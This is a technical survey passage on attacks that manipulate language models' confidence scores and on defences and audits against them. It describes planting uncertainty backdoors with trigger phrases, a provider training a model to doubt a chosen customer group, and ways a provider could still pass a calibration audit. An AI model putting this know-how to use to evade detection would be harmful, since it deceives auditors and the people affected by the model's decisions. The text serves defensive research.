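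A high AUC does not show that a detector will work when attacks are rare either, because AUC averages over all thresholds and a defender facing rare attacks can use only the strictest ones. If the suspicion scores of clean and attacked inputs were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 94.8%, the best average that Fastowski and colleagues report, would catch 74% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% but only about 20% at 0.08%. With an AUC of 90.2%, which Mahalanobis distance reached against the underconfidence attack, it would catch 57% and 9%.

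The consequences of false alarms depend on what the operator does with an alarm. If a person reviews every flagged prompt, they could miss the real attacks among 5,000 false alarms a day, and an attacker could deliberately trigger more. If an alarm only triggers a further check, such as asking the question again in a fresh context, a false-alarm rate of 5% adds about 5% to the number of model calls, which many operators could accept.

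## Comparing independent uncertainty estimates

An operator can ask a suspicious question again to get a second confidence score for the same answer. If an attacker manipulated only one of the scores, the two should disagree. The operator can treat disagreement as a warning, or combine several scores so that one manipulated score has little effect. Neither approach works if the attacker can shift all the scores together.

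Token-probability confidence, verbalised confidence and sampling-based uncertainty all come from the model that gave the answer. A probe depends on that model too, because it is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. An operator can also ask a second model to judge the answer.

### The alarm rule

The scores must be on the same scale before they can be compared. The operator uses a batch of clean questions with known answers to replace each raw score with the share of similarly scored answers that were correct. If answers with a semantic entropy near 0.61 are correct 70% of the time, an entropy of 0.61 becomes a score of 0.70.

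For $k$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$ of the same answer, the disagreement is

$$D = \max_i z_i - \min_i z_i,$$

and the alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The sotorasib answer had a token-probability confidence of 0.76, a stated confidence of 0.90 and an agreement of 0.70 among repeated answers, so $D$ is 0.20. If an attacker lowers the stated confidence to 0.40, $D$ rises to 0.36.

Setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks. The operator computes $D$ for 999 clean questions, sorts the values and uses the 990th smallest as $\tau$. The value of $D$ for a new clean question from the same source then exceeds $\tau$ at most 1% of the time, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction.

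### How much clean scores disagree

The alarm can detect small manipulations only if unmanipulated scores agree closely, and on language models they mostly don't. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with token probabilities for 30 models on eight classification tasks. When each measure was averaged over every combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between the two was 0.48. An alarm has to judge individual questions, and there the typical correlation was only 0.135.

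The same study compared stated confidence with semantic entropy on free-form answers, reversing the sign so that a positive correlation means agreement. For the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation averaged 0.40 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on CoQA, a conversational dataset.

The operator needs a higher threshold when the two scores are less correlated, because the gap between them varies more. If each score has standard deviation $s$ across questions and their correlation is $r$, the gap has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. The table assumes that $s$ is 0.15, that the gaps are normally distributed around zero, that the threshold allows a false alarm on 1% of clean questions, and that the attacker moves one score by 0.30.

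| Correlation between clean scores | Threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.51 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 97% |

The alarm would miss about six attacks in seven at the correlation measured between stated confidence and token probability. A correlation of 0.9 would make it very useful, but two scores can agree that closely because they come from nearly the same calculation, and then an attack that moves one will move the other. The defender needs scores that agree because both track correctness, and that don't share a weakness.

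An operator who changes the model or the prompt should also set the threshold again, because either change can alter how closely stated confidence tracks token probability. In the same study, the correlation between the two fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 models to 0.22 for their Qwen3 successors. Praising or criticising the model before the question raised its stated confidence by 0.2 to 0.4 on a ten-point scale and roughly halved the correlation, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.15.

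This comparison may work better with reasoning models. In *Read Your Own Mind* (2025), forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason for longer made its stated confidence as effective as semantic entropy. Equally effective scores can still disagree on individual questions, but they have less room to differ when both are more accurate.

### Stated confidence and token probability under attack

Obadinma and Zhu measured both scores for Llama-3-8B before and after their attacks on stated confidence. They asked the model to give an answer and a confidence percentage directly, and computed the other score from the probabilities of the answer options. The table averages their results over four attacks that edit the question.

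| Question set | Stated confidence, before → after | Token-probability confidence, before → after | Gap between averages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 87.1 → 83.4 | 94.0 → 93.2 | 6.9 → 9.8 |
| MedMCQA | 87.6 → 84.5 | 85.5 → 82.5 | −2.1 → −2.0 |
| StrategyQA | 43.2 → 23.4 | 92.3 → 93.8 | 49.1 → 70.4 |

The gap between token probability and stated confidence widened by 21 points on StrategyQA, where token probability rose slightly and stated confidence nearly halved. The gap widened by 3 points on TruthfulQA, and on MedMCQA both scores fell together. The scores need a common scale because they already differed by 49 points on StrategyQA before any attack.

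These averages include many questions on which the attacks failed. On TruthfulQA, random word edits lowered stated confidence on 19% of questions, by 21 points where they worked. If token probability did not change on those questions, the gap between it and stated confidence would widen by 0.21, well below a threshold of 0.51. Some of the drift also comes from changed answers.

Obadinma and Zhu found little relation between the two scores for individual questions even before the attacks. Most correlations were close to zero, and some were negative. The figures are also noisy. On StrategyQA, the correlation before the attack should hardly depend on which attack came next, yet ranged from −0.52 to 0.07 across the four attacks. The drift is real on one question set, but these results give little reason to expect a reliable detector.

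The comparison might work better against overconfidence attacks, but there are no such measurements for them. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge* advises operators to flag answers with high stated confidence and low token probability, or to check them by sampling more answers.

### Taking the median

A defender can also combine the scores without deciding which one was manipulated. Suppose two untampered scores are 0.62 and 0.70, and an attacker raises a third to 0.99. The mean is 0.77 and the median is 0.70. If the attacker instead lowers the third score to 0, the mean drops to 0.44, but the median drops only to 0.62.

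When an attacker controls fewer than half of the scores, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. With five scores, at least three are honest. The median is the third smallest, so at most two scores can lie below it, and it can't be above every honest score. The same argument shows that it can't be below every honest score.

A confidence gate that uses the median score works like a majority vote. With three scores and a threshold of 0.8, an answer passes only if at least two of the scores pass. If an attacker raises one score to 1 and the two honest scores are 0.70 and 0.75, the mean is 0.82, which passes, but the median is 0.75, which does not.

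The guarantee is loose when the honest scores are far apart. If they are 0.30 and 0.90, an attacker who controls the third can put the median anywhere between those values. The guarantee also requires at least three scores, because the median of two is their mean, which a single manipulated score can shift. It depends on how many scores the attacker moves, whereas certificates from randomised smoothing depend on how much the attacker changes the input. A single edited word could move all three scores, and the guarantee would then not hold.

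### Trained combinations

Most research on combining uncertainty scores aims to find a model's mistakes when no attacker is involved. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not consistently correct overconfidence, but combining sampling with stated confidence can help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) found that which score works best depends on the dataset and model, so an operator cannot simply choose one in advance.

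Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers that combine many scores to predict whether an answer is right. They used two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.5 models on nine datasets covering short answers, long answers and code. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and some gains appeared with only 100 labelled answers. The ECE of the best combination never exceeded 0.06.

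The gains were often small. On programming problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. But the practical advantage is probably larger, because Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test data, which an operator can't do. When they trained on one dataset and tested on a related one, the combination still did better in 23 of 28 settings.

In their experiments, combining several scores computed from the token probabilities of a single answer gave limited benefit. Combining scores computed only from the model's text, mostly by comparing ten sampled answers, worked nearly as well as combining all the scores. The token-probability scores include the average probability, the lowest probability and the entropy, which all summarise the same list of numbers, so adding more of them provides little new information. For the same reason, a median should not count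 six such scores as six separate estimates.

Chauhan and colleagues tested robustness to new datasets but not to attackers. A trained combination can be easier to manipulate than a simple average because training tends to give the most weight to the most informative score. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an attacker who raises the most heavily weighted score from 0.62 to 0.99 raises the combined score by 0.22, compared with 0.12 under equal weights. *UQLM* (2025), an open-source toolkit for computing and averaging such scores, lets operators set the weights, so those worried about attacks could cap them.

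Stated confidence can also be used to weight votes. In a small test in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge*, GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3%. This weighting gives the attacker another target, because raising the confidence of a few wrong answers could change which answer wins.

### A hybrid defence that protects answers

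*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing several uncertainty estimates under attack. It presents three defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The first rejects a question if the entropy of the model's first output token exceeds a threshold. The second is fine-tuned to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, and its certainty is the probability of "sure" divided by the total probability of "sure" and "unsure". The third removes the strongest shared direction from the model's internal representation of the text, because attackers tend to exploit such dominant directions.

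A small neural network then either chooses one version for each question or mixes their outputs. It uses 31 features, including the difference in confidence between the versions and whether they agree. The paper does not measure how much disagreement contributes.

The table gives results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, for the version that chooses. The attacks edit characters or replace words with synonyms to make the model answer wrongly.

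| System | Input | Questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3-8B | Clean | None | 51.8% |
| Hybrid | Clean | 14.1% | 95.1% |
| Undefended Llama-3-8B | Attacked | None | 24.5% |
| Hybrid | Attacked | 81.1% | 89.4% |

Much of the hybrid's protection comes from refusing to answer. It answered about 19% of the attacked questions and got 89.4% of those right, so it correctly answered about 17% of all the attacked questions, fewer than the undefended model did. These figures imply that it answered only about 2% wrongly, but the paper reports an attack success rate of 13.2%, so at least one of the numbers must be defined differently.

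The entropy check shows why the three signals complement each other. Character edits raised entropy by only 0.12 on average but made the undefended model wrong on 88% of FEVER questions. One type of synonym swap raised entropy by 0.55 and made the model wrong on 65%. An alarm based only on entropy would tend to miss the more successful attack.

This defence protects answers. Abouzaid and colleagues measured accuracy, refusals and attack success, but not calibration or how far confidence moved, and none of their attacks tried to keep the answer fixed. They leave attacks designed against the whole system to future work. As with other uncertainty alarms, the refusals could help an attacker who wants to lower the model's confidence.

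### Scores that move together

The clearest evidence on whether using separate models protects against confidence attacks comes from image classification. Obadinma and colleagues ran underconfidence attacks on a Vision Transformer, then gave the altered CIFAR-100 images to a ResNet, which has a very different design. They also tested an ensemble that averages the two models' output probabilities.

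| Model receiving the pictures | Attack on the Vision Transformer | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | None | 0.051 | 0.916 |
| ResNet | Black-box | 0.104 | 0.780 |
| ResNet | White-box | 0.196 | 0.729 |
| Averaged pair | None | 0.028 | 0.920 |
| Averaged pair | Black-box | 0.091 | 0.708 |
| Averaged pair | White-box | 0.048 | 0.637 |

The attacks transferred, but with less effect. In the paper's main test, the black-box attack cut the Vision Transformer's average confidence from 0.882 to 0.404, a much larger fall than the ResNet's. If the Vision Transformer's confidence fell as much here, the gap between the two models' average confidence widened from 0.03 to 0.38. A disagreement alarm might well detect that, though Obadinma and colleagues did not test one.

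The averaged pair's low ECE in the last row is misleading. ECE is always at least the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so with a confidence of 0.637 and an ECE of 0.048, the pair's accuracy was at most 0.685. Before the attack it was at least 0.892. The pair stayed fairly well calibrated only because it lost at least 20 points of accuracy. The attacker had to preserve the Vision Transformer's answers but not the pair's. These figures also understate the danger, because the attacker did not try to fool both models. Obadinma and colleagues expect that attacks redesigned for transfer would be more effective.

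The usual uncertainty estimates for a language model share much more than two image classifiers do. For example, averaging several samples from one model did not reduce the effect of random word edits in Obadinma and Zhu's tests. Over their three question sets, the edits lowered Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence by 6.0 points when it gave one reasoned answer per question, and by 11.5 points when the percentages from three sampled answers were averaged. For GPT-3.5, the drops were 2.5 and 3.7 points. Part of the increase may be chance, because the attack keeps any edit after which the sampled average happens to be lower. But averaging gives no protection against the alteration, because all three samples come from the same altered question.

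Asking for confidence separately did not help either. Obadinma and Zhu had the model answer first, then asked in a new prompt how likely that answer was to be right, without telling the model that it had written the answer. The attacks still lowered 26% of Llama-3-8B's confidence scores and 31% of GPT-3.5's. For Llama-3-8B, this method was less robust than asking for the answer and confidence together.

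One prompt can also work against different models. Hu and Su's invented conversation misled several open models, and combining four of them into one predictor did not restore the coverage. Taking the median over those models would have been no safer, because the attacker did not need a separate attack for each.

Attackers have already targeted several confidence scores at once. Obadinma and Zhu searched for text to add to the system prompt by testing each candidate under all four of their ways of asking for confidence and keeping the candidates with the lowest average confidence. This takes four times as many model calls, but the attacker runs the search only once.

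As with the entropy alarm, an attacker who knows the threshold can move a single score and stop just short of it. A median would limit the effect of that attack, so it makes sense for an operator to base decisions on the median and use the alarm to choose which answers to check. To get past both, the attacker has to move most of the scores while keeping them close together. That is harder, especially in text, where only a limited number of edits preserve the question's meaning.

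The operator can make manipulation harder still by choosing scores that depend on different inputs. A sentence in the system prompt that urges caution can lower every stated score, but it does not affect a second model with its own fixed prompt. A false statement in a retrieved document can make a model consistently wrong, so that sampling, token probability and stated confidence all indicate certainty. Only a score that does not depend on the document could reveal the error. But a second model without the document may be unable to answer questions that require it, and its appropriately low confidence would cause false alarms even when nothing has been manipulated.

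## Checking models whose weights or provider are not trusted

If someone has altered the model itself, a certificate against input changes still holds, but only for the altered model. Suppose an honestly trained model would give a 95% probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and the lender has trained its own model to report 60%. Smoothing might certify that no small edit to the application moves the score outside 55–65%. That bound would be correct, but the lender would still treat the applicant as a doubtful case.

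A model can be altered in two ways. A third party may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Or the provider may train the model to appear unsure about certain customers, without using a trigger.

### Backdoors that raise uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor in four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. On those questions, the training made the probabilities of the answer options more equal while keeping the original answer slightly ahead. The triggers were a short inserted phrase, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and a prompt rewritten in Shakespearean style.

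An input certificate gives some protection against the inserted phrase, because the masking and deletion bounds hold for any model, even a backdoored one. These bounds weaken with each changed word, and the Shakespearean prompt changes too many words for them to be useful. The change to "The answer is" is harder to guard against because an operator might write those words without any attacker.

Zeng and colleagues tried three defences, all on Mistral-7B with the inserted phrase. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the trigger made the model more uncertain by any amount.

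| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| ONION, which deletes words that make the text less natural | 98% |
| Removing the 20% of weights closest to zero | 76.8% |

Further fine-tuning probably failed because the clean questions never contained the trigger, so the training never penalised the triggered behaviour. ONION has the same weakness as a perplexity filter, because a trigger phrase made of ordinary words may not stand out.

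The success measure makes the results hard to interpret. A harmless phrase would raise the model's entropy on about half of all questions by chance, so 76.8% is closer to no effect than it looks. But a defence that shrank a large rise in uncertainty to a tiny one would still score 100%. The choice of model also matters, because the backdoor carried over to biomedical questions only 57.2% of the time in Mistral-7B. It did so much more often in the other three models, which might be harder to clean.

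Comparing several uncertainty estimates might not expose this backdoor either. With six options at nearly equal probability, the model's most probable answer has a probability of just over 17%, so ten sampled answers would vary widely. Token probabilities and sampling would then both indicate low confidence, and an alarm triggered by disagreement between the two estimates would not go off. Sampling would still reveal the damage, because the model now usually gives a wrong answer unless the operator always takes the most probable one.

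Defences against ordinary backdoors have improved, but no later defence appears to have been tested against an uncertainty backdoor. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. The method plants known backdoors in the suspect model, which makes the unknown one cluster with them in the model's internal representations, and then fine-tunes the model to restore normal outputs. This cut the average attack success rate to 4.41%. Against an uncertainty backdoor, the fine-tuning would have to restore the probabilities, because the backdoor leaves the answers unchanged.

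In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitor the confidence of successive tokens, because a backdoored model usually writes the attacker's chosen text with abnormally high and steady confidence. They report detecting nearly all attacks with very few false alarms in most cases. A backdoor that lowers confidence produces the opposite pattern, and a one-letter answer is too short to show steady confidence across tokens.

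Published success rates for backdoor defences should also be read with some caution. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on such defences, found weak threat models, toy datasets and a lack of tests against adaptive attackers.

### Smoothing both the text and the weights

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, aim for a guarantee against backdoors. Their user downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data. The defence has four steps:

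1. During fine-tuning, it limits the size of the weights and adds Gaussian noise to the ten layers nearest the output. Afterwards it makes 20 copies of the model, each with fresh noise.
2. It searches the input for a likely trigger by altering one segment at a time and measuring how far the model's output probabilities shift.
3. It randomly alters words, with a high probability in the suspicious segments and a low probability elsewhere.
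4. The 20 copies vote on the label.

The certificate covers only that label. If $p$ is a lower limit on the label's vote share, $d$ the number of words in the trigger and $\omega$ the probability of altering each of them, the condition is

$$p - \left(1 - \omega^{d}\right) > 0.5.$$

Twenty unanimous votes give $p = 0.86$ at 95% confidence. A five-word trigger then requires $\omega$ to be at least 0.91. The method alters words at that rate only where its search has found something suspicious. If the search misses the trigger and $\omega$ is 0.3, the term in brackets is 0.998 and the condition fails. The guarantee therefore depends on finding the trigger, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

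The certificate from He and colleagues also depends on the assumption that the smoothed, poisoned model gives the same label on a clean input as an unpoisoned model. This is plausible for labels, since a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally without its trigger. Extending the certificate to confidence would require the two models to give the same confidence score, which is a much stronger assumption, especially after adding noise to the weights.

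The reported radii look too large to be useful guarantees. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the average radius was 34.87% of the words, enough to reverse the meaning of most sentences. In one example from He and colleagues, the attacker changes "The movie is worth watching" to "The movie is not worth watching", and the defended model still labels it positive. They present this as a success, although the new sentence is negative.

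The defence gave only partial protection in tests. On Llama-3-8B, the largest model tested, triggers still produced the attacker's label 24–27% of the time across three datasets, compared with 30–31% for TextGuard, an earlier certified defence. With a different attack, the improvement over no defence was limited to 10%. He and colleagues also exclude backdoors planted during fine-tuning, which is how Zeng and colleagues planted theirs. However, an operator who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it again is in much the same position as the user He and colleagues have in mind.

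The search step may be the most useful part against confidence attacks, because it measures shifts in probability, not just changes of label. Suppose a trigger leaves the right answer at 0.20 and the other five options at 0.16 each, and damaging the trigger returns the right answer to 0.95 and the others to 0.01 each. The search would measure a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.34 between the two sets of probabilities, while altering an unimportant word would give a value near zero. Nobody has tried this on an uncertainty backdoor.

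### A provider that lowers confidence on purpose

A dishonest provider needs no trigger, because it decides during training which customers the model will doubt. Rabanser and colleagues built a training method called Mirage to show how. The provider first trains and calibrates an ordinary model, then fine-tunes it with two different losses. Customers outside the chosen group get the usual cross-entropy. For customers inside it, the training pulls the output towards a nearly even distribution over the $C$ labels, in which the correct label $y$ gets

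$$t(y) = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and every other label gets $(1-\varepsilon)/C$. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct label gets 0.6 and the other 0.4. The model still gives the right answer, but any rule that sends scores below 0.8 to a lengthy review will catch the whole group.

The small bias $\varepsilon$ towards the correct label hides the manipulation from an auditor who checks only accuracy. On a loan dataset, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy in the targeted group fell from 93.6% to 51.3% with $\varepsilon = 0$, which such an auditor would notice, but was 93.7% with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

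They also prove that a provider can add neurons that detect a chosen range of input values and raise the logits for those inputs by any amount, without changing any other output. Proving that a network computed its outputs correctly is therefore not enough to rule out manipulation, because the altered network correctly computes the manipulated score.

### The calibration check

Confidential Guardian, their defence, relies on a mismatch that Mirage creates. The targeted customers have low confidence but high accuracy, so they show up as underconfident in a batch of reference cases with known answers. The auditor sorts these cases into bins by confidence and requires

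$$|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)| \le \alpha$$

in every bin $B_m$, for a public tolerance $\alpha$. The test ignores the direction of the gap, so it would also catch a provider that inflated its scores.

The table gives results on five datasets. The last column is the gap in the bin that Mirage targeted. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on every dataset.

| Data | Group made uncertain | Share of data | ECE, before → after | Gap in targeted bin |
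|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | A rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100, sorted into 20 broad classes | Willow trees | 1.0% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace, predicting age from photos | White men | 22.9% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit, predicting loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.114 |
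| Adult, predicting income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.092 |

Checking every bin matters because ECE averages calibration error over all predictions, so it can stay low even when a small group is badly miscalibrated. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03, the manipulated Credit and Adult models would both pass.

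The CIFAR-100 result probably makes detection look easier than it is. Changing the scores of 1% of the images can move ECE by at most 0.02, but ECE rose by 0.116, so the fine-tuning must also have changed the scores of many other images. A more careful provider would avoid those extra changes.

The bin gaps on the loan and income data are small because honest cases share the bin with targeted ones. The targeted loan applicants had a confidence of about 0.60 and an accuracy of 94%, a gap of 0.34. The measured gap was a third of that, which suggests about two honest, well-calibrated cases for every targeted one. An auditor could avoid this dilution by checking each customer group separately, but would have to guess the groups, and few would think to test applicants under 35 with poor credit who want home improvement loans.

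The tolerance also has to allow for chance. If a bin's true accuracy is 60%, the bin needs about 1,000 cases for the measured accuracy to fall within 0.03 of that 95% of the time. With 20 cases, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 0.2. A failed check therefore calls for an investigation. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point on the grounds that honest models can also be badly calibrated.

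### Proving the result without revealing the model

The provider won't hand over its model, and the auditor can't trust a calibration figure that the provider computed alone. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by convincing the auditor that one particular model passes the calibration check, without revealing anything else.

The provider first commits to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. For each reference case, it proves that the committed weights produce the probabilities it uses, that it put the case in the right bin, and that it added the case's confidence and correctness to the bin's hidden totals. The auditor learns only whether every bin passed.

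To keep the hidden numbers honest, the two parties share each one between them. For a hidden value $x$, the provider holds $x$ and a tag $M$, while the auditor holds two secret keys $K$ and $\Delta$, with

$$M = K + \Delta \cdot x.$$

With $x = 7$, $K = 3$ and $\Delta = 5$, the tag is 38. To claim that $x$ was 8, a provider would need a tag of 43, which it can't work out without knowing $\Delta$. Real keys come from a range too large for guessing. The auditor doesn't see the tag, so it learns nothing about $x$. When the provider adds two hidden values, it also adds their tags, and the auditor adds the matching values of $K$, so the equation still holds for the sum. Calibration totals are mostly sums, so this part of the proof adds little overhead.

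Most of the computing time goes to proving the model's outputs. Rabanser and colleagues ran the proofs for the small models on a laptop and estimated the time for the image models. The totals below are their time per case multiplied by the size of each reference set.

| Data | Time per case | Reference cases | Total time | Total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.42 s | 9,000 | 1 hour | 25 GB |
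| Adult | 0.73 s | 9,769 | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 s | 4,741 | 18 days | 6 TB |

An annual audit of a loan model is practical. For the image model, Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using fewer reference cases, though using fewer cases also makes the bins noisier.

### How a provider could still pass

The proof guarantees that the provider ran the check correctly, but the check can still miss manipulation. For example, the provider can choose a larger $\varepsilon$, which lowers confidence less. The next table shows the overlap between the targeted group's confidence scores and everyone else's. When the overlap is high, the provider can no longer single out the group by its scores.

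| Data | Confidence aimed for | Gap in targeted bin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.60 | 0.114 | 0.12 |
| Credit | 0.75 | 0.073 | 0.28 |
| Credit | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.49 |
| UTKFace | 0.22 | 0.329 | 0.11 |
| UTKFace | 0.54 | 0.215 | 0.56 |
| UTKFace | 0.82 | 0.091 | 0.91 |

A lender who reviews every application with confidence below 0.8 can aim for a confidence of 0.75 on a targeted group. If the auditor's tolerance is 0.1, the model passes the audit, and the lender delays the targeted group along with some other applicants. The auditor could lower the tolerance, but that would require a larger reference set.

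A more serious limitation is that the check can find a problem only among customers whom the reference set includes. When Rabanser and colleagues removed increasing shares of the targeted group from the reference data, detection became steadily harder on every dataset. Even after they removed the whole group, the model still looked slightly underconfident, probably because the training had also lowered its confidence for similar customers. That slight underconfidence would be easy to mistake for ordinary miscalibration.

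It therefore matters who chooses the reference cases. The protocol also works with a hidden set that the provider supplies, which requires fewer resources, but a dishonest provider would leave the group out. If the auditor supplies the set, the provider should commit to the model's weights before seeing it. Otherwise the provider could train the model to behave well on those cases.

Underconfidence and overconfidence in the same bin can also cancel. Suppose a bin at confidence 0.6 holds 20 targeted cases, of which 19 are right. If the provider makes the model overconfident on 20 other cases, so that they fall in the same bin but only 5 are right, the bin's accuracy is 24 out of 40, or 0.6. This matches its confidence, so the audit would not detect either error. Checking each group separately would make this manipulation harder to hide.

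The audit also applies only to the committed model. A provider could commit to an honest model and use another one for its customers, unless it has to prove each customer's score against the same commitment. On the loan model, these proofs would take about 0.42 seconds per decision.

### What a large language model would need

Nobody appears to have published a proof of calibration for a large language model, but work in 2026 made progress on the main component. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the trainer commits to a model's weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how the committed model scores on them. Because the auditor picks the texts after the commitment, the trainer cannot adapt the model to the test.

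For an input of 512 tokens, generating the proof takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can verify it in under half a second. Liang and colleagues obtained these times by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete audit could take longer.

Their protocol can prove a model's average loss, the difference in loss between two groups, and measures of memorisation and safety, but they do not include calibration error. The group comparison is the closest to what an auditor of a dishonest provider needs. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for most customers and 0.60 for a targeted group, the average loss is 0.05 for the first group and 0.51 for the second. But an honest model would also have a higher loss on a group that asked harder questions. Calibration distinguishes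 manipulation from harder questions because it compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

A calibration check should add little to the time needed for such a proof, since the final scoring step takes at most 1.5% of the proving time. The number of questions is the larger problem, because ten bins with 1,000 questions each would take about 15 days for the 13-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. An auditor could accept a looser tolerance to use fewer questions, or the provider could use more cards.

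The amount of computation needed for a check also depends on the confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, one pass through the model gives the probability of each option. Verbalised confidence takes little more if the model always picks the most probable token, because a single pass over the question and the finished answer shows whether the model would have chosen each token. Sampling-based uncertainty takes one pass for every sampled answer, and the provider must also prove that it didn't choose the random numbers to produce disagreement.

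Proving the training itself would show directly whether a provider had used a loss like Mirage's, but this is much further from being practical. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning runs and lists ECE among its measures of model quality, but this does not mean that it proves the ECE.

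Good reference data is also harder to collect for a language model than for a loan model. A loan model uses a fixed list of customer features, so an auditor can at least check which combinations are missing. A language model could have low confidence on questions written in a certain dialect, or about one medical condition, and no list covers every such group. The audit must also keep the system prompt constant, because its wording alone can change a score.

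A provider could get around even a good audit by altering both the weights and the system prompt. It could train a backdoor into its model and commit to the weights. The model would pass the calibration check because none of the reference questions contains the trigger. The provider could then add the trigger to the system prompt whenever a customer from the chosen group asks a question. To rule this out, the provider would have to prove for each answer that the model received only the customer's question and the system prompt that the auditor tested.
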